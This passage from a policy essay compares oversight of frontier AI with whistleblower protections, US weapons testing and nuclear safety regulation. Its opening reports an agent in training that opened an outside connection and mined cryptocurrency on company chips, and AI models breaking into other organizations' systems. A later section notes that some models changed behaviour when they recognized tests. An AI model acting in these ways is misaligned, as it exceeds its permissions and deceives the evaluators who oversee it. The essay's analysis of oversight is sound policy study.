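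### What silence from China would mean

Chinese developers have disclosed at least one related problem. Around the end of 2025, a research team at Alibaba published *Let It Flow*, a technical paper about an agent that misbehaved in training by opening a connection to an outside computer and using the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba's firewall flagged the activity. But no Chinese developer appears to have publicly reported that its model entered another organization's systems, as four American developers did in 2026.

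This silence is weak evidence that no such break-in happened. Suppose there was a 50 percent chance that at least one occurred at a Chinese developer in 2026. If the developer would have published it 80 percent of the time, silence lowers the chance that it occurred to 17 percent. If the developer would have published it only 10 percent of the time, silence lowers the chance only to 47 percent. These numbers are invented to illustrate that silence is reassuring only where companies usually disclose their failures.

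Chinese companies may have had fewer such incidents, perhaps because their models were less capable of hacking or because they ran fewer tests of this kind. They may also have reported some to the CAC in confidence, in which case Chinese regulators could know more than the public does. Or they may not have looked for incidents. Anthropic found its own only when it searched for break-ins, and no victim had reported one.

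The public silence leaves outsiders with less material for judging Chinese developers. It doesn't establish whether state direction is the cause, because American companies might also have stayed silent if OpenAI had not gone first.

### Employees and their contracts

When a company doesn't report a problem, its employees may be the only people who know about it. OpenAI once made it expensive for them to speak out. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a departing researcher, risked losing nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on the agreements.

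That June, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to give up such agreements and create an anonymous way to report risks to the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked for protection if they went public after other routes had failed. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help, they argued, because those laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the dangers they feared were not illegal.

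SB 53 addresses part of this complaint. It protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. The company can't use a contract to prevent such a report.

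Sayidali and colleagues criticize SB 53 because its first ground for whistleblowing depends on the same high threshold for catastrophic risk. The second ground is more useful than their criticism suggests. The law prohibits large developers from breaking their own published safety frameworks or making misleading statements about following them, and an employee can report either violation without estimating how many people might die.

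A bigger weakness is the list of protected people, which Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports was narrowed by late amendments. An engineer who works on making a model faster and happens to see a failed safety test may not be a covered employee. Another California law would still protect that engineer for reporting a violation of SB 53, but not for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

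The rules on evidence favor covered employees. Once an employee shows that a report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This helps with the hardest part of most retaliation cases, which is proving the reason for the dismissal. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders cannot easily tell who is right.

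Congress is considering wider protection. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill and added coverage for contractors. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The protections would still have to appear in the final text, and Grassley's 2025 bill has not become law.

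Under securities law, an employee who believes that a company has misled investors about safety can also report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Since Anthropic listed its shares in November, federal law has also protected its staff from retaliation for reporting fraud against shareholders, as it does for employees of other public companies. A government project has no investors, so its staff could not report problems this way.

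### Turning to the press

SB 53 doesn't protect employees who go to journalists, but some have done so anyway. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer thought their strongest internal models could be released safely. It also reported that those models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

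This is valuable information about models that nobody outside the companies could examine, and it reached the public without their approval. But it is hard to check, because readers can't tell how many employees "many" refers to, which tests went wrong or how dangerous the results were. The companies' replies lend it some support. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. Six days later, Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model, but nothing shows that the article caused the delay.

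An employee can also resign and explain why. In September an Anthropic researcher quit publicly over AI risks, and the warning spread widely. According to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, sources told Semafor that the resignation was a main motive for a bipartisan AI safety bill that three senators were negotiating. Publicity can therefore get lawmakers' attention faster than a confidential report, but the employee loses a job and the company loses someone who was worried about safety.

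### Secret government work

Government employees have better protection than private AI engineers when they report safety dangers. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act already covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, the standard that Grassley's bill would extend to AI companies. Staff building AI in an ordinary, unclassified government laboratory could therefore report a dangerous model without showing that anyone had broken a law.

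But a frontier project would probably be classified, and the act doesn't protect employees who disclose classified information to the public. It also excludes the main intelligence agencies. Giving national defense secrets to a journalist is punishable by up to ten years in prison, and courts have not accepted the public interest as a defense.

Intelligence staff and contractors have an approved route to Congress. Under a 1998 law, they can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. If it does, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. An urgent concern can be a serious problem or a violation of law in intelligence activities, but not a difference of opinion about public policy. An agency could argue that a dispute over whether a model is safe enough is a difference of opinion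 about policy.

The route also depends on the officials it is meant to check. In 2019, an inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent. The Justice Department advised that the complaint didn't qualify, and the acting director of national intelligence didn't forward it to Congress within seven days. Congress received it only in late September, after the inspector general had told the committees it existed. Trump dismissed that inspector general the following April.

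Other rules forbid agencies from retaliating against intelligence whistleblowers, including by revoking their security clearances. But whistleblowers' appeals mostly stay inside the executive branch, and courts rarely question clearance decisions. An employee who loses a clearance usually can't do the job anymore, so an agency can end someone's career without formally firing them.

Employees of defense contractors have somewhat stronger rights. They may report a substantial and specific danger, or gross mismanagement of a contract, to members of Congress, an inspector general, or the Defense Department officials who oversee the contract. If their employer retaliates and the department doesn't remedy it, they can eventually sue in federal court. The law gives them no right to reveal classified information to someone without clearance. Insiders on military projects have sometimes forced changes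 despite such limits, as Air Force colonel James Burton did in the 1980s over tests of the Army's Bradley fighting vehicle.

### Paying people to report

The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company that has cheated the federal government and keep part of the money recovered. The case stays secret while the Justice Department decides whether to take it over. The whistleblower normally receives 15 to 25 percent of the recovery if the department takes the case, and 25 to 30 percent if it doesn't. The company pays three times the government's loss, plus penalties.

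Suppose a company sells the Defense Department a model for $40 million and falsely certifies that the model passed a required safety test. If the court treats the whole price as the loss, the company owes $120 million. An employee who exposed the lie could then receive $18 million to $30 million, which could make up for a lost career.

But the act only punishes lies told to get government money. If the company had honestly reported the failed test and the department had bought the model anyway, the employee would have no case, even if the model was dangerous. In a classified program, the government can also ask a court to keep out evidence that would reveal state secrets, which can end a lawsuit.

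Employees also can't use the act against a federal agency, so if the government took over an AI company and ran the laboratory itself, its employees would lose the reward for exposing a false test result. In this respect, private companies building AI for the government are easier to oversee than a government laboratory.

China also pays people who report hazards. National workplace-safety rules from 2018 set the reward for exposing a major hazard or violation at 15 percent of the resulting fine, with a minimum of 3,000 yuan and a maximum of 300,000 yuan (a little over $40,000). Rewards are also available to people who expose hidden deaths, a sensible measure given that local officials have sometimes falsified accident figures. The Work Safety Law forbids employers to dismiss workers or cut their pay for reporting safety problems.

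Citizens can call official hotlines about workplace hazards, illegal online content and other problems, and the CAC opened a line for cybersecurity incidents in 2025. In September 2019, the State Council, China's cabinet, told officials to create a system for whistleblowers and other insiders, with large rewards and strict protection for people who report serious violations or major risks.

### Li Wenliang

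On December 30, 2019, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned former classmates in a private online group about several patients who appeared to have SARS. Screenshots of the message spread. On January 3, 2020, the police summoned Li and made him sign a reprimand for making false statements. He caught COVID-19 and died on February 7.

In March 2020, a national investigation found that Wuhan police had improperly reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the outbreak. The police withdrew the reprimand and apologized, and in April the authorities named Li a martyr. China's government can therefore admit that officials punished the wrong person, but it did so only after the early weeks when doctors' warnings could have done the most good.

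Li was warning colleagues outside the official channels, not reporting a company or claiming a reward. He got one detail wrong by calling the disease SARS, when it came from a new, related virus. An AI engineer's first warning is likely to be just as imprecise. If officials can treat an honest mistake as a rumor, people will wait until they are certain, and a warning about a fast-moving danger may come too late.

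One case can't show how Chinese officials treat most whistleblowers. The outbreak was politically sensitive, and local police acted before the national government had a clear public position. A worker who calls a hotline about an unsafe mine may be treated much better, particularly if national officials already want to close unsafe mines. The system seems most dependable when a report helps the authorities enforce an existing policy. Officials might be less receptive to a report of an unexpected danger in an AI model that the government is proud of.

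### One failed test in three settings

Suppose an engineer on a safety team discovers that a new model failed a safety test that checks whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, but managers record the result as a pass and carry on. The engineer's options depend on who runs the project.

| | California company | Classified project at a US defense contractor | Chinese company |
|---|---|---|---|
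| Whom the engineer can tell | Managers, an anonymous internal channel, the attorney general, a federal authority | Cleared managers, an inspector general, authorized people in Congress | Managers, the CAC, official hotlines |
| Main protection | SB 53 | The defense contractor whistleblower law | General rules on reporting and employment |
| If the engineer tells a journalist | No protection under SB 53, and a possible lawsuit | A possible prison sentence | Possible dismissal or police action |
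| What the outside authority can do | Seek up to $1 million per violation | Investigate and recommend action | Delay or remove a public service |

At the California company, the engineer is a covered employee and could start with the anonymous channel. The company would have to give monthly updates on its investigation and normally tell its directors about the report each quarter. If the launch is next week, the directors might not hear in time, so the engineer might go straight to the attorney general. A false pass in the company's published safety report would probably violate SB 53, so the engineer wouldn't have to argue that the danger is catastrophic. If the company retaliated, a judge could order it to stop while the case continued. The attorney general could seek a fine but couldn't use SB 53 to block the launch.

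On the classified project, the engineer would lose much of that protection. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the lawful activity of the federal government. State officials would lack the clearance to see the evidence. The engineer could report to the Defense Department's inspector general, who could investigate without relying on the contractor. But the department that wanted the model would decide whether to stop using it. If the contractor had used the false result to get paid, the engineer might also have a case under the False Claims Act.

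The engineer at the Chinese company could contact the CAC, an agency with much more power over the launch. If the company planned to offer the model to the public, the CAC could withhold approval, and it would have its own reasons to punish a developer that submitted false documents. But the filing standard doesn't require a test for help with biological weapons, so the company might never have sent the CAC the result. China's workplace-safety law protects people who report hazards at work but probably doesn't cover this danger, and the country has no whistleblower law written for AI employees. If the authorities treated the project as a state secret, the engineer would face criminal risks much like those on the American classified project, and would have no independent court or rival party in the legislature to turn to.

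## Defense procurement: a state buyer and private builders

The engineer on the classified project would have reported to the same department that wanted the model. American weapons programs have had this conflict of interest for decades. The government sets the goal and pays, private companies design and build the weapon, and an office in the Army, Navy or Air Force manages the purchase. That office is supposed to catch the contractor's mistakes, but its staff also want the weapon to succeed. A government that took charge of frontier AI would probably start by hiring contractors too, since the people who know how to build the models work for private companies.

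### Who gains from good news

A contractor earns most of its money once production begins, so a test that delays production costs it money. The officer in charge of the program may hold the job for only a few years, and looks successful if the weapon stays on schedule. Senior commanders worry that Congress will spend the money elsewhere if it hears about problems, and some members of Congress have a local factory to protect. Without lying, these people can put off a difficult test, choose an easier one, or leave doubts out of a summary.

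Congress's audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), studied these incentives in the 1980s. *Live Fire Testing* (1987) concluded that realistic tests threatened people who were rewarded for getting a weapon through procurement, though GAO did not question anyone's integrity. For most weapons already in service, the military did not have to act on bad test results or slow production because of them.

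### The Sergeant York gun

The Army wanted the Sergeant York, two radar-directed 40-millimeter guns on a tank chassis, to protect troops near the front from helicopters and low-flying aircraft. GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986) traces the program from its start in February 1977, when the Army planned to have the first systems ready in about six and a half years. The Army intended to buy 614 for $4.04 billion.

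To save time, the Army used parts that already worked in other weapons, postponed much of the testing until after production began, and mostly left the contractors alone. During the first phase, it supervised them only through their reports and a two-day meeting with each company every three months. The project manager warned in 1978 that this might produce too little information to justify the budget. The information did prove insufficient, and the Army lost its 1981 production money, which delayed the decision to start production by 18 months.

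Two companies built competing prototypes of the gun, and both performed poorly in 1980. GAO had advised the Army to develop both further before choosing. The Army chose Ford Aerospace in May 1981, so it no longer had a rival design to compare with Ford's. The contract offered fixed prices for three annual orders, but the Army had to accept each one by a set date, regardless of how well the gun worked. Waiting for better test results risked losing a good price. The Army placed the first two orders, for 146 guns at a target price of $789 million.

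Testing became less independent as the problems grew. GAO's *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability* (1983) found that the Army had abandoned its planned reliability tests because the prototype was unacceptable, and that the contractor and the project manager were jointly directing some of the replacement tests. GAO's *Army's Acquisition of the Division Air Defense Gun* (1984) found that the Army's data sheets on test results left out some information.

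The first attempt at realistic battlefield trials ended in June 1985, in the fourth year of production. Separate tests of contract compliance had just shown that the gun met 141 of 163 specifications (86 percent), but it was much less reliable than one would expect from that figure.

| Measure | Required | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Time between failures, power and aiming system | 260 hours | 36 hours |
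| Time between failures, whole gun | 37 hours | 21 hours |
| Share of time ready for use | 90% | 64% at most |
| Average repair time | 0.5 or 1 hour, depending on the type of repair | 2 hours |

The Army evaluated the battlefield trials three times, and the conclusions became more favorable at each higher level of the hierarchy. Its experimentation center examined more than 1,200 opportunities to engage aircraft and concluded that the gun was ineffective. The Army's test agency left out some trials because it thought the aircraft in them posed no threat. It decided that the gun had met the Army's standard, but acknowledged the standard's limitations. The official version, from the Army secretary's office, dropped that warning and found the gun significantly better than the older one it was meant to replace. The Pentagon replied that the final evaluation had used additional and more valid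 data.

A new Pentagon test office outside the Army reviewed the same trials. It found that the gun failed to protect friendly forces and was only a marginal improvement. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger accepted that judgment and canceled the program on August 27, 1985, after the Army had received 64 guns. The Pentagon had already paid $1.8 billion, according to Time. Weinberger said the cancellation would save $3 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *DIVAD gun gets the axe* (1985).

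The state could therefore stop a weapon it had wanted for eight years, but only after someone outside the Army had read the results. Haste alone doesn't explain the failure, since the Army bought a rocket launcher under a similar accelerated plan and had it ready only four months late. The launcher was simpler, and its schedule included a final realistic test before full production.

### The Bradley and the choice of targets

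The Bradley is an armored vehicle that carries infantry into battle alongside tanks. Air Force Colonel James Burton, who supervised tests for the Pentagon, doubted that its aluminum armor would stop Soviet weapons. The Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?* recounts Burton's fear that a hit would ignite the fuel and set off ammunition stored beside the crew. He wanted the Army to fire real weapons at Bradleys loaded for combat.

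The Army fired 68 shots in its 1985 tests of the Bradley, but only ten at a fully loaded vehicle, and it aimed all ten to avoid the ammunition. GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1986) found that the conditions the Army chose made the vehicle look less vulnerable than it was. The Army also tested only the cavalry version, which carried five soldiers, not the infantry version, which carried nine.

General Maxwell Thurman defended the tests before a House subcommittee in January 1986, in testimony reproduced in *regarding bradley fighting vehicle* (2023). He said the Army had no need to test hits it already knew would be catastrophic, and that random shots wouldn't produce usable data. Pentagon officials had approved the plan and observed the tests. Army officials told Stars and Stripes (1986) that the Bradley was not designed to stop antitank weapons.

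A test that leaves out the worst hits can't show how many soldiers would die in combat, though Thurman had a point about efficiency, since every destroyed Bradley was one fewer to test. The Pentagon's analyst counted five casualties from one of the shots the Army did fire, while the Army counted three, partly because it didn't consider a ruptured eardrum a casualty.

For the next round, the Army proposed aiming inside an ellipse around the vehicle's center, where it claimed 68 percent of hits would land. This was a mistake because the 68 percent figure is the share of shots that fall within one standard deviation of the center in a single direction, such as left to right. When shots scatter both sideways and up and down, an ellipse extending one standard deviation in each direction contains only 1 − e^(−1/2), or about 39 percent. In combat records for one antitank weapon, the figure was 29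 percent. The error mattered because the Army was moving less vulnerable parts toward the center, where it would have aimed.

A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, then designed a method based largely on random selection, and the Army adopted it. GAO's live-fire report said that earlier investigators had found no intentional bias, but that only some kind of random selection could avoid suspicion of it. A 1998 television comedy based on Burton's book portrayed the tests as essentially rigged, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Key Pentagon Testing Office Faces Deep Cuts*.

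The same GAO report describes a clearer failure to pass on bad news. The Army had also fired at a comparable foreign vehicle to put the Bradley's results in context. It loaded that vehicle with substitute American ammunition, which was generally more explosive than the original and could have made the damage worse. An unreleased Army draft acknowledged this, but the report that Congress received in December 1985 left it out and concluded that the Bradley was the less vulnerable of the two.

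The tests did improve the vehicle. The Army moved ammunition inside the Bradley and planned to add armor to 4,500 of the 6,800 it expected to buy, according to GAO's *Army's Modifications To Improve the Bradley Fighting Vehicle's Survivability, Reliability, and Performance* (1987). Congress also passed a law requiring realistic tests of new armored vehicles and munitions before full production.

Burton left the Air Force, and a senator and a representative said it had forced him to retire for criticizing the tests. They called for an investigation. The Pentagon's inspector general had already cleared the Air Force in a report the two lawmakers called "incomplete and misleading", according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). Burton's case shows that an insider who wins a technical argument can still lose their career, although contractor whistleblowers now have stronger legal protection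 than he had.

### The F-35 and the cost of building first

The Sergeant York suffered from concurrency, the practice of producing a weapon before its testing is finished. The Pentagon did the same on a far larger scale with the F-35 fighter, which it chose Lockheed Martin to build in 2001. It ordered the first production aircraft in 2007, when flight testing had barely begun. In 2012, Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, called starting production that early "acquisition malpractice".

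Tests then found faults in a design that was already in production. In 2010, for example, a bulkhead in the Marine Corps version cracked about 1,500 hours into a durability test planned to last 16,000. Congress's auditors estimated in 2013 that reworking aircraft from the first ten production orders would cost about $1.7 billion. The Pentagon's test office still counted 873 unresolved deficiencies at the end of 2019, including 13 of the most serious kind.

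The formal operational tests began in December 2018 and ended in September 2023, after an unfinished simulator delayed them for years. The Pentagon approved full production in March 2024, but the approval made little practical difference because Lockheed had already built about 1,000 aircraft.

Supporters of concurrency can reply that the older fighters were wearing out and that most of the faults were fixable. The $1.7 billion is also small beside the program's expected lifetime cost of more than $2 trillion. Concurrency did more harm to oversight by making it unrealistic to stop the program. Once several countries depend on an aircraft and thousands of people build it, a bad test result leads to repairs or a higher budget, and rarely to cancellation.

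### What the test office can stop

In September 1983, Congress created the office that judged the Sergeant York. The *Fact Sheet* from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, says Congress acted after rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York failed embarrassingly in tests. The president appoints the office's director, the director of operational test and evaluation, with Senate confirmation. The director reports to the defense secretary and Congress, not to the service buying the weapon.

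In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use a weapon in realistic conditions against a simulated enemy. The director reviews the services' plans for these tests and publishes an annual report. Before a major weapon can go into full production, the director must also report whether the tests were adequate and whether they showed the weapon to be effective and suitable for combat.

The law requires that report but doesn't require it to be favorable, so the defense secretary can approve production even after a damning one. The office also can't block the smaller orders that come before full production, even when they add up to 1,000 fighters. Its main power is to make it hard for a secretary or Congress to claim ignorance. That was enough to stop the Sergeant York because Weinberger was under pressure to cut spending and accepted the office's findings.

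Governments can also move a program out of the office's reach. POGO's *Big Dreams Still Need Oversight* warned that a memo by Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld threatened the office's power over missile defense. The live-fire law lets the secretary waive full testing after certifying to Congress that it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's weapons-testing office from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said it was doing redundant work that the law didn't require, and expected to save more than $300 million a year. Greg Williams of POGO replied that Congress wanted someone to evaluate weapons "outside the chain of command that develops and promotes them", POGO's *The Bunker* (2025) reported. According to Military Times, unnamed sources said that the office's plan to oversee tests of Golden Dome, President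 Trump's missile defense project, had helped trigger the cuts. If they were right, Hegseth, who oversees weapons development as well as testing, weakened the office partly because it was about to check a project he wanted.

Hegseth's memo couldn't change the law, so the smaller staff must still report on every major weapon before full production. The office oversees more than 200 programs, or more than four per employee. It will probably have to examine fewer of them closely or rely more on the services' own analysts, whose evaluations of the Sergeant York were much more favorable. The damage would be slow to appear, because a flaw that testers miss may not be discovered until soldiers use the weapon. The office is outside the armed services, but the cuts show that its budget and staff still depend on the defense secretary.

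### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon now buys AI models as well as weapons. It signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In a later dispute, Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

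When negotiations failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. The label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). It bars the military from using Claude and defense contractors from using it in Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and got opposite results.

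In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the first designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She found that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticizing the government, and that they had no real basis for believing the company would sabotage its model.

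On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the majority's reasons. Restrictions built into Claude had more than once prevented it from doing what government users asked, and Anthropic and the Pentagon had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas military operation. The majority accepted that such a supplier could be unreliable in wartime. It also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for regulation.

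Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic said it was considering further review. Lin's ruling remained in effect, but it did not restore the company's military business while the second designation stood.

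The Pentagon has a good argument that a private company shouldn't decide how an elected government fights. If Claude refused an order during an operation, soldiers could die, and voters couldn't remove Anthropic's managers. But the department could have dealt with that danger by ending the contract and buying from someone else. The designation went further by also restricting what other contractors could use.

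That could discourage suppliers from being candid. In the earlier cases, officials or contractors left out bad news about a weapon. Anthropic stated its limits openly, and the Pentagon used them as evidence against it. Another AI company might now drop similar limits, or keep quiet about doubts that its model is reliable enough to choose targets.

Private ownership gave Anthropic some power to resist, because it had other customers and could sue. The director of a government laboratory who refused the same uses could be fired. But competition also helps the Pentagon, which can turn to suppliers with fewer objections. Congress could settle the question for all of them by deciding which uses are lawful.

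### Where the comparison breaks down

The Pentagon is the main customer for an American fighter jet, and often the only one, so it can order changes, refuse to pay or cancel. It has much less power over a frontier AI developer with millions of other users. Anthropic's $200 million contract was worth about a quarter of one percent of the $81 billion it raised by going public. Purchasing rules would therefore be a weak way to oversee American AI companies unless the government became a far larger customer or used other laws.

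A weapon also has a specification. The Army knew how often the Sergeant York should break down and could measure the shortfall, although the gun's 86 percent pass rate shows that meeting specifications can reveal little about performance in battle. Nobody writes a complete list of what a general-purpose model should be able to do before training it. Developers and users discover some abilities months after release, so an evaluator may not know which dangerous abilities to test for. Some AI models have also recognized that they were being tested and changed their behavior, which a gun can't do.

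The buyer's interests differ too. An army wants its guns to work, so it benefits from honest testing even when the results embarrass a program manager. But many of the worst AI risks come from models that work very well, and a military buyer could have the same mixed motives about those models as the NSA. An operational test office for AI would need instructions to look for harm to outsiders as well as mission failure.

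Faults released through concurrency can be easier to correct in software than in aircraft. Lockheed had to rework its aircraft one by one, while an AI company can update a model on its own servers for every customer at once, provided it finds the fault in time and nobody has copied the weights. But a new model can reach millions of people on its first day, with no slow production line to limit the damage. The Army had 64 Sergeant Yorks when Weinberger canceled the program. The closest equivalent to a small first order is a release to a few trusted partners, which helps only if someone outside the company examines the results before the wider release.

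## Builders that policed themselves: nuclear programs and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Pentagon's test office could contradict the Army because it was outside the Army. American nuclear weapons plants, Soviet power reactors and the Boeing 737 MAX had either no outside checker or one that left much of the checking to the builder's own employees. A democratic state owned the weapons plants, an authoritarian state owned the reactors, and private shareholders owned Boeing. The three cases therefore allow a rough test of whether independent checking matters more than ownership.

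### The Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to help private companies build nuclear power plants and to decide whether those plants were safe enough to license. The AEC already ran the country's nuclear weapons program and set its own safety rules there.

The two jobs came into conflict in the mid-1960s. Scientists working for the AEC estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill 45,000 people, compared with 3,400 in a 1957 study of smaller reactors. The AEC did not publish the new estimate, and it released the working papers only in 1973, under pressure from a Freedom of Information Act request. The figure assumed an extremely unlikely accident, so the AEC had some reason to fear that people would misunderstand it. But the AEC was also trying to win support for reactors, which made it a poor judge of what people living near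 them should know.

Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 and gave its licensing work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had no duty to promote nuclear power. Another new agency took over the weapons plants, which passed to the Department of Energy in 1977. The NRC had no authority over the plants, so the department oversaw the safety of its own weapons production.

### Rocky Flats

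Rocky Flats, a factory near Denver, made the plutonium cores of American nuclear weapons. The government owned it and hired private contractors to run it, first Dow Chemical and then, from 1975, Rockwell International.

In September 1957 a fire burned through the filters that should have kept plutonium inside the building. The AEC and Dow knew that some had escaped but told nearby residents very little. After another large fire in 1969, independent scientists tested the soil outside the plant to see whether that fire had released plutonium, and they found some. The AEC accepted the finding but said most of the plutonium came from waste drums that had leaked outdoors. Residents learned of the earlier releases only because of these independent tests.

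James Stone, an engineer at the plant, warned Rockwell in 1982 that its plan to mix toxic sludge with cement wouldn't work. Rockwell laid him off in 1986, and he went to the FBI the next year. The Energy Department acknowledged in an internal 1986 memo that some of the plant's waste facilities were illegal.

On June 6, 1989, dozens of agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency searched the plant. These agencies could investigate another part of the federal government because environmental law, unlike nuclear safety at the weapons plants, had enforcers outside the Energy Department. Rockwell pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million.

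Stone also sued Rockwell under the False Claims Act. A jury found that the company had cheated the government, but in 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that Stone couldn't receive a share of the money. He had correctly predicted that the cement blocks would fail, but not why, so he had no direct knowledge of the facts behind the verdict.

### A safety board that advises

Congress had decided before the raid that the weapons plants needed outside oversight. *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Offenhauer, 2009) traces the decision to the Chernobyl accident, the easing of the arms race, and revelations about the aging plants. The September 1988 law that created the board included many features that GAO had recommended.

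The board has five seats for experts in nuclear safety. It can investigate, issue subpoenas, hold public hearings and require reports from the Energy Department. Its main power is to send formal recommendations to the energy secretary, who can reject them but has to respond. It can't fine the department, license a plant or order one to close. Some lawmakers had wanted a stronger regulator, but opponents feared that safety rules could delay weapons production enough to amount to "unilateral disarmament".

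The board's advice still had influence. In its first year it made recommendations on four major sites, according to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1991). For example, it pressed the department to deal with plutonium that had collected in the ventilation ducts at Rocky Flats. Offenhauer found that energy secretaries accepted every formal recommendation in the board's first two decades and wrote plans to carry them out. The board commissioned that history, and written plans don't show that the repairs were made, but the record suggests that advice can be effective when an official must respond to it.

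The board still has its legal powers, but it now lacks the members and documents it needs to use them. By August 2026 it had only one member, according to nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), a campaign article that blames administrations of both parties for the empty seats. Without a quorum, the board can't issue formal recommendations. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reports that the chair also complained to Congress about lacking access to unredacted reports, operational databases and schedules of highly hazardous work.

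### What Soviet designers knew before Chernobyl

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on April 26, 1986, was an RBMK, a Soviet design cooled by boiling water. Steam absorbs far fewer of the neutrons that sustain a chain reaction than water does, so in some conditions more steam increased the reactor's power, which produced still more steam.

Control rods could stop the reaction by absorbing neutrons, but they had a dangerous flaw. Each rod had graphite attached below its absorbing part. When a rod was all the way up, its graphite hung in the middle of the core, above 1.25 meters of water. An emergency stop drove the rod down, and the graphite pushed that water out. Because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, the stop briefly sped up the reaction at the bottom of the core. The rods took 18 seconds to go in fully.

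Soviet engineers found this effect in late 1983 while starting up two reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the other at Chernobyl, in the unit that later exploded. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency, includes a Soviet commission's account of what followed. The chief designer told all plants with RBMK reactors about the problem and proposed a limit on how many rods operators could fully withdraw. Nobody imposed the limit, and the matter was apparently forgotten.

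Operators knew even less about an earlier warning, a 1975 accident at an RBMK near Leningrad that released radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel. The experts who studied the accident asked for a faster emergency shutdown system, which suggests they understood the design was also at fault, but nobody told the people running the other plants.

After the Leningrad accident, the rules required operators to shut a reactor down if the control rods in the core provided less than the effect of 15 full rods. According to an account from the operators' side in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, staff at Chernobyl thought this limit was meant to keep power even across the core. But a low number also strengthened the effect of steam and could make the emergency stop dangerous. The Soviet commission cited calculations, made after the Chernobyl accident,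 that with the equivalent of seven rods an emergency stop would add to the reaction for its first eight seconds. The computer that calculated the number stood about 50 meters from the control desk and needed 10 to 15 minutes for each result.

The operators also made serious mistakes. When they couldn't reach the power level planned for a safety test, they changed the procedure on the spot and ran the test at less than a third of that level. The IAEA's advisers criticized them for this. The advisers couldn't say for certain that the rods caused the final surge, but they thought the rods' flaw had probably been decisive.

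Until 1984 the Soviet nuclear safety regulator was a division of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. It had been separate for about two years when the reactor exploded, but the advisers found that regulation was still not independent in practice. They concluded that independent review and formal approval of changes "would have gone a long way towards averting the accident altogether". That conclusion is counterfactual, but a reviewer would have had plenty to find, since the Soviet commission listed nine articles of the country's own nuclear safety regulations that the design violated.

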